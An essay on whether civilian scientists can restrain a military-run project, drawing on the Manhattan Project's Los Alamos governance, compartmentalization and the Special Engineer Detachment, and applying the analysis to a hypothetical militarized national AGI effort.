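# Civilian scientists under military command, from the Manhattan Project to a national AGI effort

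## Civilian status, military command and what counts as a check

Armies that need advanced science have usually had to employ people who trained and made their careers outside the military. The best-known case is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran it, and civilians did most of its science. Several writers on AI policy have proposed, or warned of, a similar government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. This raises the question of whether the people building AGI under a general's command would restrain the project or lose their independence.

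A militarized AGI project is a state effort to build AGI whose managers answer to a military chain of command, whoever formally employs the staff. A government could create one without hiring anybody. Most people with the relevant skills now work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If an officer gave orders to the managers of a frontier lab, the engineers below them would be working in a militarized AGI project with the same employer and salary as before. A lab that sells a finished model to the Pentagon doesn't meet this definition, because its managers still answer to its own board.

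The US Department of Defense and the military services employ about 680,000 civilians, alongside roughly 1.3 million active-duty troops (Brooks 2025, *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*). In the formal sense Brooks describes, a civilian is anyone who is neither enlisted nor commissioned. That includes the President, a physicist at an Army laboratory and a programmer whose company holds a Navy contract, so knowing only that someone is a civilian tells us little about whether they may refuse an order or quit.

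### Four ways to hold the same job

In the United States, a technical worker on a military project can be a civilian, a contractor, an officer or an enlisted soldier. When a project combines them, they do the same technical work under different rules.

| Position | Who gives the orders | May the person quit? | Sanction for refusing an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant | A supervisor in the agency, who may be an officer | Yes, at any time | Discipline or dismissal, usually with notice and a right of appeal |
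| Contractor's employee | The company's managers | Yes, under ordinary employment law | Discipline or dismissal by the company |
| Commissioned officer | Superior officers | Only if the service accepts the resignation | Court-martial |
| Enlisted soldier | Officers and noncommissioned officers | Not before the enlistment ends, unless the service agrees | Court-martial |

Civil servants have the clearest right to leave. Under the federal rule on resignation, in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 5* (2025), an employee may resign at any time, choose the date and have the reasons entered in the official record. This right also applies in an emergency. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal civil service, states in *May an agency deny an employee the right to resign or retire* that employees may leave even if their agency needs them during a pandemic.

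A civil servant who stays and refuses an order risks dismissal, and protection against that has weakened for senior employees. Most federal employees have a right to notice before removal and can appeal to the independent Merit Systems Protection Board. In February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a final rule for Schedule Policy/Career, a class of career posts without those rights (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Schedule Policy/Career*). The class is for jobs that influence policy, and the President decides which jobs those are. On June 3, 2026, President Trump moved about 8,000 high-ranking posts into it, according to *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (Hsu, 2026). The order applies to positions rather than named people, and an appendix lists the positions by agency, as OPM's director told department heads in *Executive Order Implementing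 Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (Kupor, 2026). *Trump strips civil-service protections from thousands of feds* (Wagner, 2026) reported that the list includes Defense Department posts, and the Miami Herald (2026) found that it also includes senior staff who oversee artificial intelligence.

Most of the listed posts are at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. A research scientist a few grades lower on a government AGI team would therefore probably keep the right of appeal, while the scientist's director might not. It is hard to tell how long that would last. Unions were challenging the new class in two federal courts by March 2026, and in October a federal judge, Jesse Furman, rejected the broader claim that the President's constitutional powers permit firings outside civil service law altogether. Furman wrote that accepting this argument would "unsettle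 the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system", as Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*.

A contractor's employee takes orders from the contractor. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for government purchasing, an agency may not exercise "relatively continuous supervision and control" over a company's staff unless a statute allows it (*Personal services contracts*, 2026). The agency can order a particular result and reject work that falls short. The rule is meant to stop agencies from getting around civil service hiring laws by using contractors' staff instead of appointing employees. Contracting officers look for signs that a contract breaks this rule, including work on a government site, with government equipment, in direct support of the agency's mission, for more than a year. A militarized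 AGI project in a guarded government data center would show all of these. Its general would need statutory authority to direct the company's engineers day to day, or would have to pass instructions through the company's managers, who could soften, question or simply relay them.

For people in uniform, refusing an order can be a crime. The military code, in *Title 10—Armed Forces*, covers regular members of the services from the day they join, including those awaiting discharge after their enlistment ends. Anyone under the code who willfully disobeys a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer can face a court-martial, and in wartime the maximum penalty is death. They may refuse an illegal order, but they risk a court later finding that the order was legal.

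Officers can offer to resign, but the military can refuse. In the Navy, the needs of the service govern the response to a resignation, according to the personnel rules on MyNavyHR. The Air Reserve Personnel Center's *Officer Resignation of Reserve Commission* also warns part-time officers that discharge is not automatic and that the right to resign has limits. In *Springstead v. Claytor*, a Marine lieutenant learned in July 1977 of a transfer to Okinawa, where dependents could not come along. In August the lieutenant submitted a resignation effective October 1978, at the end of a four-year service obligation, but the Commandant of the Marine Corps disapproved it.

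Military law applies to civilians only in limited circumstances. It covers those who accompany a force "in the field" during a declared war or a contingency operation (a category of military operation defined in statute), a description that hardly fits staff at a laboratory in Virginia. But a civilian who enlists becomes a member of the armed forces as soon as they take the oath. A government that wanted more control over its engineers could therefore put them in uniform without changing their desks, tasks or colleagues.

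### Exit, voice and the four actions open to staff

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the standard terms for what unhappy members of an organization can do. They can leave, which he called exit, or object, which he called voice. Hirschman thought economists had focused too much on exit and political scientists too much on voice, and that both had missed how each affects the other. A credible threat to leave can make managers listen, but where leaving is easy, the people most inclined to object are often the first to go.

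The political theorist Brito Vieira describes how resignations affect those who remain. The organization loses the voices of the people who left, and the rest may also have lost the colleagues who would have led them. A few quiet departures by prominent dissenters can then relieve the pressure inside. A discreet resignation may therefore be convenient for a general whose scientists are restless. A resignation is more damaging when the person who leaves is hard to replace or gives the reasons in public.

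Hirschman's exit and voice cover four actions by technical staff: leaving, refusing a task, objecting inside the organization and objecting outside it. Refusing a task is partly exit and partly voice, since the person withdraws from one piece of work but stays in the job, and the refusal also communicates a message. Objecting inside includes anything from speaking to a supervisor to petitioning the head of government, as long as it goes through official channels. Objecting outside means going to legislators, the press or the public without the organization's consent.

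Suppose a general orders a team to connect a new model to a military network before its safety tests are complete. A civil servant on the team can resign that afternoon. A contractor's engineer can refuse, and the company must then decide whether to support the engineer or send someone else. An Army officer can offer to resign but must carry out the order in the meantime if it is lawful. An enlisted programmer can do little except object up the chain of command and then comply. Taking an objection outside the project is risky for all of them if the work is secret, partly because the government can withdraw the security clearances they need for their jobs.

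The same example shows a weakness in individual refusal. When a civilian in a mixed workforce declines a task, the general can give it to a soldier instead. The refusal stops the work only if the available replacements also refuse or lack the skill.

### Three conditions for a staff check

A "staff check" occurs when technical staff change, delay or expose a decision because they know about it, have leverage and reach someone able to act. Much dissent has none of these effects, so it doesn't count as a staff check. Any of the three conditions (knowledge, leverage and access) can fail while the others hold.

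Civilian scientists can check a decision only if they learn of it in time. An engineer who tunes one component may not learn that the general plans to skip the safety tests until the model is already running on the network. Secrecy rules can cause this delay even when no one silences a dissenter.

Leverage is the ability to make a decision more difficult or damaging for those who want it. It usually comes from scarce skill, as when nobody else can finish the work on schedule, but it can also come from reputation or from a document that would embarrass the project if released. A scientist who is indispensable in a project's first year may be easy to replace once the design exists, so late objections can have little force even when they are better informed.

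To count as a check, an objection must reach a person or body with the power to change the decision, such as the commander, the commander's superior, a minister or a legislature. A petition that gets no further than an aide does not meet this condition, however many people signed it. Neither does a warning to a friendly official whose department has no say in the decision.

The hardest part of the definition to establish is the word "because". If the general postpones the connection after a protest, the protest may have worked, or the network may not have been ready. Good evidence would be a record made at the time in which the decision-maker gives the staff's objection as a reason, or a comparison with a similar decision that met no objection. Participants' memoirs are weaker evidence, since people tend to overstate their own influence. A check also has to be distinguished from ordinary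 technical advice. Engineers often change decisions by warning that a design will fail, and a competent commander wants them to. The most informative cases are those in which the staff oppose something the commander wants to keep.

The definition does not imply that the staff are right. Scientists could use their leverage to block a sound decision or to protect their own standing, and this would still count as a check.

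### Absorption and its signs

Absorption happens when technical staff come to accept the organization's goals and discipline, or lose any practical means of opposing them. These are very different experiences for the scientist, who may still wish to object in the second case, but one term covers both because they affect the commander's freedom of action in much the same way.

An observer could look for several signs. In internal memos, staff stop debating whether to build something and write only about how to build it. They begin to enforce secrecy on one another without being told to, or treat a colleague's objection as disloyalty. When someone refuses a task, a replacement does it and the work stays on schedule. People leave without giving reasons. The remaining staff learn about major decisions from the news.

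Silence alone is poor evidence, because it can come from agreement, fear, ignorance or fatigue. Agreement can mislead too, because a scientist who joined a weapons project to defeat an enemy, and still holds that aim at the end, has not "come to accept" anything. Showing absorption by conviction requires evidence of what people thought before they joined, or evidence that their original reason for joining disappeared while they carried on. Absorption and a staff check can also exist together, because people who fully share a project's purpose may still stop a reckless step, and their evident loyalty may help them get a hearing.

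The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Janowitz Citizen* summarizes the sociologist Morris Janowitz's argument that the military and civilian society each become more like the other. If their skills and styles of authority also converge, within limits, scientists might settle into a military project with little coercion, but their commanders might just as easily pick up some of the scientists' habits of argument.

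### Civilian control of the military

A staff check differs from civilian control of the military, though civilians may do the restraining in both. Civilian control is a constitutional arrangement. In the United States, as Brooks describes it, the framers made military commanders subordinate to an elected President and gave Congress the power to declare war and to raise, support and make rules for the armed forces. Appointed officials such as the Secretary of Defense act under that authority. A physicist or machine-learning engineer on a project's staff is also a civilian, with expertise and sometimes leverage, but nobody elected or appointed that person to supervise a general.

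The Trump administration has rested much of its case for Schedule Policy/Career on this difference. In its February 2026 rule, OPM (2026) defended quick dismissal for employees who "obstruct the democratic process by intentionally subverting Presidential directives". The White House's June order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, presents the power to remove such staff as a protection for self-government through an elected President. The argument is strong against an engineer who secretly slows a lawful program that the President has approved, since that engineer substitutes a private judgment for a public one. It is much weaker against an engineer who tells the Secretary of Defense that a general has been hiding failed safety tests, because this staff check strengthens civilian control by giving the responsible official the facts. Lawful testimony to Congress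 is closer to the second case, even when the President would rather Congress not hear it, because Congress has military powers of its own.

Civilian control determines who decides, but it does not ensure that the decision will be cautious. Brooks notes that President Trump fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's highest-ranking officer) and the senior lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in the first two months of his second term. Brooks concludes that civilians were then firmly in control of the military. If a President in that position ordered a militarized AGI project to take a dangerous but lawful step, the general in charge would be bound to obey. Congress could still intervene. The technical staff might be able to act sooner, but they would be resisting an elected official with no authority except their knowledge of the work.

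## From scientists in uniform to a civilian laboratory under a general, 1917 to 1943

After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the Army often commissioned scientists as officers. The physicist Robert Millikan ran research for the Signal Corps as a lieutenant colonel. In 1918 the Army took over the poison-gas research that a civilian agency, the Bureau of Mines, had begun, and many of the chemists finished the war in uniform, as members of the new Chemical Warfare Service. One of them, James Conant, left as a major and later became president of Harvard.

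For the next war, President Roosevelt instead created an explicitly civilian body, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), in June 1940 and put the engineer Vannevar Bush in charge of it. When the NDRC absorbed the government's existing uranium committee, it dropped that committee's Army colonel and Navy commander, according to the Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*. A year later Roosevelt set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) above the NDRC, with Bush as its director and Conant as head of the NDRC.

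OSRD worked mainly by contract. A university agreed to investigate a problem, employed the scientists, and charged the government for its costs and overhead. The historian Robert Seidel (1992), in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, found that the University of California's overhead charge began at 50 percent and fell to 30 percent in the spring of 1942. The same university ran an underwater sound laboratory in San Diego where about 600 employees did secret research, so large, secret projects didn't require scientists to join the military. Baxter (1968), in *Scientists Against Time*, argues for civilian organization on the grounds that officers are too busy in wartime to think deeply about technical matters, and that temporary government staff can take chances that permanent staff can't.

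### Groves's plan and the January meeting

An atomic bomb needed factories as well as research, and in March 1942 OSRD approached the Army about building them. The Army put Groves in charge of the project that September. The physicists studying the bomb's design were scattered across the country. John Manley, who coordinated their experiments, could not discuss the work by telephone and had trouble getting them to write. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the Berkeley theorist who oversaw them, wanted to bring them together in one laboratory. In November he and Groves chose a boys' school near Los Alamos, New Mexico, as the site.

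Groves wanted the laboratory's scientists to be commissioned officers. Conant supported this, and Oppenheimer agreed. Thorpe (2006) relates in *Oppenheimer* that he got a crew cut and went to the Presidio, an Army post in San Francisco, to begin enlisting as a lieutenant colonel. He told Robert Wilson, a young physicist from Princeton, that a "people's army" was fighting this war. Wilson thought he was a bit crazy, and doubted that scientists could function at all if they followed orders without question. Thorpe cites one of Groves's biographers, who suggests that Oppenheimer's willingness to run a military laboratory may have been the deciding factor in his selection as director. If so, Groves had chosen a man who wouldn't oppose him on this, and any resistance would have to come from other physicists.

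Oppenheimer badly needed those physicists. In November 1942, he wrote that nobody then on the project had the qualifications of three experimentalists he wanted to hire (Oppenheimer, 1942). One was Robert Bacher of Cornell, who was on leave at the Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Of the men Oppenheimer had approached, only Bacher had agreed to come by January 1943.

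On January 30, Oppenheimer met Bacher and three other physicists: I. I. Rabi, the deputy director of the radar laboratory, and Edwin McMillan and Luis Alvarez of Berkeley. Seidel's undated article *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* places the meeting at the Biltmore Hotel in New York, while Thorpe places it at MIT. Bacher asked Oppenheimer who would have final authority over the laboratory. Bacher later recalled that "it took some time to get it out of him", and that the answer horrified them.

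Bacher and Rabi based their objections on their experience with officers in their radar work. They expected rank to override scientific expertise and keep people from talking freely. They told Oppenheimer that a lieutenant colonel would have no say in a hierarchy of military men. Both threatened to have nothing more to do with the project if Groves's plan went ahead, and Rabi said that none of them would come.

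Oppenheimer passed their reasons on to Conant. One was that a divided staff would quarrel and lose morale. He gave more weight to another, that whenever military superiors issued an instruction, "the whole Laboratory would be forced to follow" and would lose its scientific autonomy. This may be why nobody proposed letting each scientist choose between a commission and a civilian post. A civilian physicist would have gained little if the laboratory's director was under military orders. Oppenheimer also warned that, because of the solidarity among physicists, a refusal would mean that he lost the men from MIT and that many who had already planned to join would reconsider.

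### The Groves–Conant letter

Groves and Conant (1943) replied on February 25 in the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, which confirmed Oppenheimer as scientific director and set out how the laboratory would run. They let him show the letter to people he hoped to recruit, so its terms were in effect an offer to the physicists as well as instructions to him.

Groves and Conant's central term delayed military staffing until the second of two periods of work. In the first, the staff would do experimental studies "on a strictly civilian basis", under a contract between the War Department and the University of California much like the usual OSRD contract. The second would involve large-scale experiments with dangerous materials and begin no earlier than January 1, 1944. During that period, commissioned officers would make up the scientific and engineering staff, which Groves and Conant justified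 by the danger of the work and the need for special security. They expected to offer commissions to many of the civilians, but nobody would have to accept one.

That last promise protected the right to quit, which Hirschman calls "exit", but gave nobody a right to stay on as a civilian. If only officers could serve on the scientific staff in the second period, a physicist who declined a commission would presumably have had to leave.

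Groves and Conant also divided up authority over the project:

| Person or body | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Military Policy Committee | Control of the whole project, including the laboratory's goals |
| General Groves | Executive responsibility for the whole project, under the committee's direction |
| Conant | Advice on scientific problems and help in setting research policy |
| Scientific director (Oppenheimer) | The scientific work, and secrecy among the civilian staff and their families |
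| Commanding officer of the post | Military personnel, civilians' living conditions, guards and trespassers |

Bush chaired the Military Policy Committee, with Conant as his deputy. The other members were Major General W. D. Styer of the Army and Rear Admiral W. R. Purnell of the Navy. On paper, a civilian engineer headed the committee that directed General Groves. *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (1943) described the same arrangement that June, with the work under Groves's immediate supervision and the committee's general direction. This was a form of civilian control, but presidential appointees exercised it, and the laboratory's own scientists had no seat on the committee.

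Within the site, the terms favored the scientists. The commanding officer reported to Groves and had no authority over research. Even his guards were there to maintain the secrecy precautions that Oppenheimer, the scientific director, thought necessary. Oppenheimer was to set policy with the advice of his scientific staff. He had to keep both Conant and Groves informed, so he could turn to Conant, a fellow scientist, if he disagreed with Groves.

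The university, the formal employer, offered much less protection. It could hardly question the general's instructions, since neither its Regents nor their secretary, Robert Underhill, knew what the laboratory was for. Groves's side told Underhill that the laboratory would never have more than 250 people or spend more than $7.5 million a year. For security reasons, the university had no representative at Los Alamos with authority comparable to Oppenheimer's or the military commander's. It handled purchasing and business management, and protecting the scientists from the Army was mostly left to Oppenheimer.

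The January meeting was only part of the reason for the university contract. Seidel calls the contract a compromise between Groves and scientists who would work only on a civilian project. But he also dates the first plan for an OSRD contract with the university to a letter of January 23, a week before Oppenheimer met Bacher and Rabi in New York, so some kind of university contract was already being planned. The physicists more clearly succeeded in postponing the commissions.

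### Bacher's resignation and the end of the plan

Bacher accepted the compromise and agreed to head the Experimental Physics Division, but he submitted his resignation at the same time, to take effect if the laboratory became military. He arrived in June 1943, according to Caltech's *Robert F. Bacher Oral History Interview*. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert Bacher's Interview* (1983), the historian Martin Sherwin said he remembered Bacher threatening to walk out if he had to put on a uniform. Bacher corrected him, saying he would have resigned over the whole laboratory becoming a military project, "because I knew you could not run it that way."

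The dated resignation was clever because an ordinary threat to quit grows less believable as a scientist settles into the job, moves a family and becomes absorbed in the problem. Bacher had already written his resignation, so to carry out the plan in 1944, Groves would have had to lose a division head in the middle of the work or persuade him to withdraw it.

Rabi declined to join full time, though Oppenheimer had offered him the post of associate director. Thorpe reports that Rabi considered his radar work more vital to the war, which suggests that his refusal was not another protest. As an outside consultant, he still helped the laboratory keep its independence. He coached Oppenheimer before meetings with Groves, who grudgingly allowed his frequent visits as an exception to the site's isolation. Rabi also suggested the laboratory's structure of divisions and groups, borrowed from the radar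 laboratory at MIT.

The scientists remained civilians after January 1, 1944. Soldiers did join the technical work, many through the Special Engineer Detachment (SED), but none of Oppenheimer's original recruits had to put on a uniform at Los Alamos. Bacher said in 1983 that, as far as he knew, Groves never raised the subject again, and he believed that the general had come to agree with him. A 1946 War Department report casts doubt on that. It devoted a section to Rabi's attitude and traced many of the troubles in running Los Alamos to his "determined position" in favor of a civilian laboratory. But the difficulties that planners had expected from a civilian organization did not appear, and the change to a military one proved unnecessary.

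There is stronger evidence that the physicists delayed the plan than that they ended it. Oppenheimer reported the objection to Conant at the time, the new terms followed within weeks, and the War Department, which had reason to resent Rabi's influence, later confirmed that influence. This makes the episode a good example of a staff check, although Bacher and Rabi were not yet on the staff. They learned of the plan in time, could withhold something Groves needed, and reached him through Oppenheimer and Conant. It is harder to tell whether Bacher's standing resignation also helped to end the plan, because Groves had little reason to reorganize a civilian laboratory that ran without the expected difficulties.

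### Why the physicists could bargain

Los Alamos had to compete with other war projects for scarce scientists. Oppenheimer set out to recruit 33 physicists, but only 15 came, by Seidel's count in the same article. He could not get John Van Vleck from Harvard, even though Conant was its president, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran Berkeley's own Radiation Laboratory, would not release Franz Kurie. The shortfall reflects this competition and shouldn't be read as 18 refusals to serve under the Army. Groves told the University of California's president that other war work had already taken up most of the country's scientists, and that because they were civilians they had "complete freedom in their choice of jobs."

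The other projects also made it easier to turn down Los Alamos. A physicist who did so could go on building radar, and nobody could call that shirking. Groves and Conant appealed to patriotism in letters to reluctant recruits, stressing the importance of the sacrifice, but the recruits were already contributing to the war in ways they thought valuable.

Groves could not easily replace Bacher or Rabi with someone more willing, because the likely replacements shared their objection. Hans Bethe, whom Oppenheimer wanted to lead the theoretical work, had also dealt with Army officers at MIT and agreed with Bacher that a military regime would be too inflexible. Oppenheimer feared that even physicists who had accepted would withdraw. The physicists had no formal organization, but they knew one another from a small profession and had worked together on radar, which was enough for Oppenheimer to treat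 them as a bloc.

Bacher and Rabi also acted before they joined. In January 1943 they were under no orders from Groves and had good jobs to return to. If they had accepted commissions and then found they disliked military authority, they would have needed the Army's consent to leave. Even so, Bacher had to press Oppenheimer to learn who would be in charge. A recruit who didn't ask might have found out only after moving to New Mexico.

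Civilian status was less secure for younger scientists without this standing, who depended on draft deferments to stay out of uniform. Security officers suspected Giovanni Rossi Lomanitz, a former student of Oppenheimer's who worked at the Berkeley laboratory, because of his left-wing politics. In late July 1943 he learned that his deferment had been canceled. Oppenheimer asked the Manhattan Project's New York headquarters to intervene, but every appeal failed, and Lomanitz went into the regular Army.

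Oppenheimer was vulnerable too. His appointment did not become final until mid-July, when he received his security clearance after Groves overrode military intelligence's concerns about his Communist connections. Captain Peer de Silva, a security officer at Los Alamos, argued that the Army could make or destroy Oppenheimer's reputation and should impress this on him, partly to produce a more "loyal attitude" among his staff. The scientists had won a civilian director who could speak for them to Groves, but he depended on Groves to keep his job.

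Even the delayed plan discouraged some people. Edward Condon, the laboratory's associate director, resigned in April 1943 mainly over secrecy, but he also complained in his letter that talk of possible militarization was "morbidly depressing".

The physicists at the January meeting had bargained over who would run the research. They asked for no say over how the Army would use a bomb, and none of the reasons that Oppenheimer relayed to Conant concerned this. The bomb's use may have seemed remote. After a conference at Los Alamos in April 1943, Bacher and Rabi privately put the chance of finishing one in time for the war at about fifty-fifty. The letter from Groves and Conant gave the physicists no say over the weapon's use, and made Oppenheimer responsible for reaching the Military Policy Committee's goals at the earliest possible date.

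## Compartmentalization and the mixed workforce of the Manhattan Project, 1943 to 1945

Under the terms Groves and Conant gave him, Oppenheimer controlled secrecy among the civilian staff at Los Alamos. The rest of the Manhattan Project followed Groves's stricter practice of compartmentalization, which he later called the heart of security. He described the rule as giving a person "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else", in a passage that the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* reproduces.

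Compartmentalization predated Army control of the project. Refugee physicists in the United States had tried in 1939 to keep papers on uranium fission out of the journals, and the NDRC required compartmentalization and security clearances from 1940. The NDRC and OSRD applied compartmentalization mainly to research, and the Army extended it to factories and purchasing. The Army divided plant blueprints so that nobody could learn much from any one part, and asked manufacturers to make a piece of equipment in one place and assemble it in another. Its regulations put employees in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work.

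### Limits on contact

The project's main sites worked on separate parts of the problem. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago studied reactors and plutonium. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the isotope that could fuel a bomb, and Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium. Los Alamos designed the weapon. Nobody could travel from one site to another without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

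In June 1943 Groves met Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, to decide what information the two scientists' laboratories could exchange. They limited it to information that would help the work at both sites. The agreement named the people who could take part and excluded production reactors, weapons and timetables. To discuss the most sensitive subjects, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the rules might prove too strict.

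The limits on sharing timetables soon caused trouble. Los Alamos needed to know when uranium and plutonium would arrive, but the estimates it received that summer were vague and contradictory. Its Governing Board, made up mostly of division heads, said it could not schedule the work and needless delays would follow. The board wanted a full-time representative at Oak Ridge. In November it won permission for Oppenheimer to visit the plants.

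Security staff also controlled what people could tell outsiders. Residents of Los Alamos left their outgoing letters unsealed for censors to read, and the censors opened incoming mail too. Richard Feynman, who was then a young theoretical physicist, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that residents had to "volunteer" for this because the government had no right to censor domestic mail. He enjoyed baiting the censors with puzzles and codes. The rules did allow him to criticize how the Army ran the site, even in a letter to his senator.

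Elsewhere, counterintelligence agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers to watch people they suspected. Agents also accompanied the leading scientists as bodyguards. Colonel Boris Pash, who investigated Oppenheimer in 1943, proposed that Oppenheimer's bodyguards also monitor him.

Opposing the rule could add to a scientist's troubles. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the Chicago laboratory, openly attacked compartmentalization and thought scientists should lead the project. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Groves drafted a letter in October 1942 asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard for the rest of the war, and only a hasty telegram from Compton stopped it. In June 1943, security officers recommended ending surveillance of Szilard, but Groves ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results".

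Los Alamos was more open because Oppenheimer insisted that its scientists had to discuss one another's problems. The Army accepted free discussion inside the laboratory in return for a remote site and tighter limits on outside contact. The laboratory held a weekly colloquium for staff with scientific degrees or equivalent training. Speakers sometimes left out figures of military value, but anyone who attended regularly would have had a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's progress. Technicians and other employees without such training could not attend.

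### Security, focus and delay

Groves thought compartmentalization improved efficiency as well as security by making people "stick to their knitting". He argued that the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy anyone's scientific curiosity. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, he said that he had to force scientists and engineers to stop "searching for perfection". He described finding the Chicago physicists working on four or five ways to cool a reactor. Within an hour he had cut the list to two, with helium probably his first choice. DuPont's engineers later found problems with helium, and the project went back to water. The story supports Groves's case for limiting options, but it also shows why he needed specialists who could reopen a decision.

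The historian Stanley Goldberg argues in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that Groves understood that the scientists' contributions were crucial but only one of many critical components. If Groves was right, a physicist's frustration is a poor measure of how well the whole project was running, because a rule that slowed a laboratory might still have helped a construction company finish a plant.

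Many scientists thought compartmentalization delayed the bomb. Szilard told Congress after the war that it had kept people from realizing how much uranium-235 they could produce, and that they could otherwise have had the material eighteen months earlier. His claim is hard to test, and he had reasons to resent Groves. The physicist James Franck is a more persuasive witness because he conceded part of the Army's case. In September 1945 he said that the officers had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but he called the country's wasted talent and lost time a "stiff price."

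Feynman's visit to Chicago early in the project suggests how such waste could happen. His colleagues at Princeton sent him to learn about the bomb by going from group to group and asking each for a problem. One group had spent three months on a problem, and Feynman suggested an approach that solved it in half an hour. He was unusually gifted and may have embellished the story, so it can't be taken as typical. But he could help only because someone outside his own group was free to explain the problem to him.

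The secrecy policy also contributed to Condon's resignation from Los Alamos. He told Oppenheimer that it meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". He left within about six weeks and spent the rest of the war as a consultant on uranium separation at Berkeley, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Edward Condon*. The project kept some of his expertise, but Oppenheimer lost a senior colleague just as the laboratory was starting. Condon's departure had no visible effect on the rule. Groves and the two laboratory directors still made their restrictive agreement that June, and Condon could not publicly explain his reasons without breaking the secrecy he objected to.

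The rule's record on security is mixed. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) takes its count of leak investigations from the project's own declassified history. Most traced leaks came from carelessness or ignorance, but the National Counterintelligence Center counts about a hundred instances of espionage. Agents discovered Soviet contacts at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories during the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, did more useful spying at Los Alamos, but counterintelligence did not learn of any spying there until after the war.

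Groves could have blamed these leaks on the open discussion that Oppenheimer had protected. Greenglass may well have learned more at Los Alamos than he would have in a stricter laboratory. Open discussion is harder to blame for what Fuchs learned, because he was a theoretical physicist working on the bomb and needed detailed knowledge for his own work. Compartmentalization can limit what a spy learns from colleagues in other groups, but it offers little protection against a spy whose job requires the secret.

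### The danger at Oak Ridge

The strongest evidence against the rule concerns safety. According to Feynman, staff at Oak Ridge were having trouble measuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained, and written instructions from Los Alamos hadn't helped. The physicist Emilio Segrè wanted to go and see their work. The Army objected that it kept all information about Los Alamos in one place, but Segrè insisted. At the plant he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

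The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much at once. It did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons cause fission far more effectively. In water, a small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb can start a chain reaction that releases enough radiation to kill people nearby.

Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to inspect the whole Oak Ridge plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities, one for solutions and one for dry powder. Feynman then took the results to Oak Ridge, where he found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stock of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall, which were close enough to contribute to the same reaction.

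The plant had a simple physical remedy: it could add cadmium to its solutions to absorb neutrons and keep the boxes farther apart. But the colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow the rules unless they understood them. He then used a warning that Oppenheimer had given him in case the plant's ablest technical people were missing from the meeting. They were present, but Feynman still said that Los Alamos "cannot accept the responsibility" for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel went to the window, thought for five minutes and let him explain. Engineers at Oak Ridge then formed groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plants.

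Feynman told this story decades later, as comedy, with himself as the unlikely hero. His remark that the plant would have blown up overstates the hazard he himself described. If his account of the meeting is right, this was a staff check. Los Alamos had learned of the danger in time and could withhold its assurance of safety, and Feynman reached an officer with the power to relax the secrecy. This was more than routine technical advice because he was opposing secrecy the Army wanted to keep.

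The warning depended on luck, though. Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge to correct measurements, not to inspect safety, and the Army had tried to keep him away. The workers handling the uranium could not have given the warning themselves, because nobody had told them what it could do.

### The Special Engineer Detachment

The project's leaders needed young technicians and junior scientists but expected to lose many of them to the draft. They were reluctant to ask local draft boards for deferments because they couldn't reveal why they needed the men. Their solution was the Special Engineer Detachment (SED), a unit of soldiers who would do technical work in the project's laboratories and plants.

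The Army approved the Special Engineer Detachment (SED) on May 22, 1943. Its initial size was 334 enlisted men according to the National Academies' *Identifying the Veteran Population* (2025), but 675 according to Seidel's *Scientists in uniform* (1993). Recruiters looked for candidates in an Army program that trained soldiers at universities and on a national roster of scientific personnel. They also interviewed soldiers at Army camps and received the names of graduate students from engineering schools.

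Late in 1943 the draft began to take fathers and men who had held occupational deferments. Oppenheimer predicted disaster. The project then did much more to protect its staff, and by the end of the war it had processed more than 60,000 deferment actions across its sites. But in February 1944 the War Department prohibited deferments for men under 22 who worked for the Army or its contractors. Seidel describes how the Army drafted some of the younger civilian scientists and sent them back to Los Alamos as members of the SED. They could return to the same laboratory but no longer had the right to quit.

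Nearly 475 SED soldiers had reached Los Alamos by the end of 1943. The usual figure for 1945 is 1,823, which the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973) dates to October, after the war had ended. Most had backgrounds in mechanical, electrical or chemical engineering, but only about 29 percent had college degrees, so many must have had practical training or an unfinished degree. Some already had doctorates. Spivey (2025), in *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project*, notes that many worked directly with the scientists, while others were machinists or electronics technicians.

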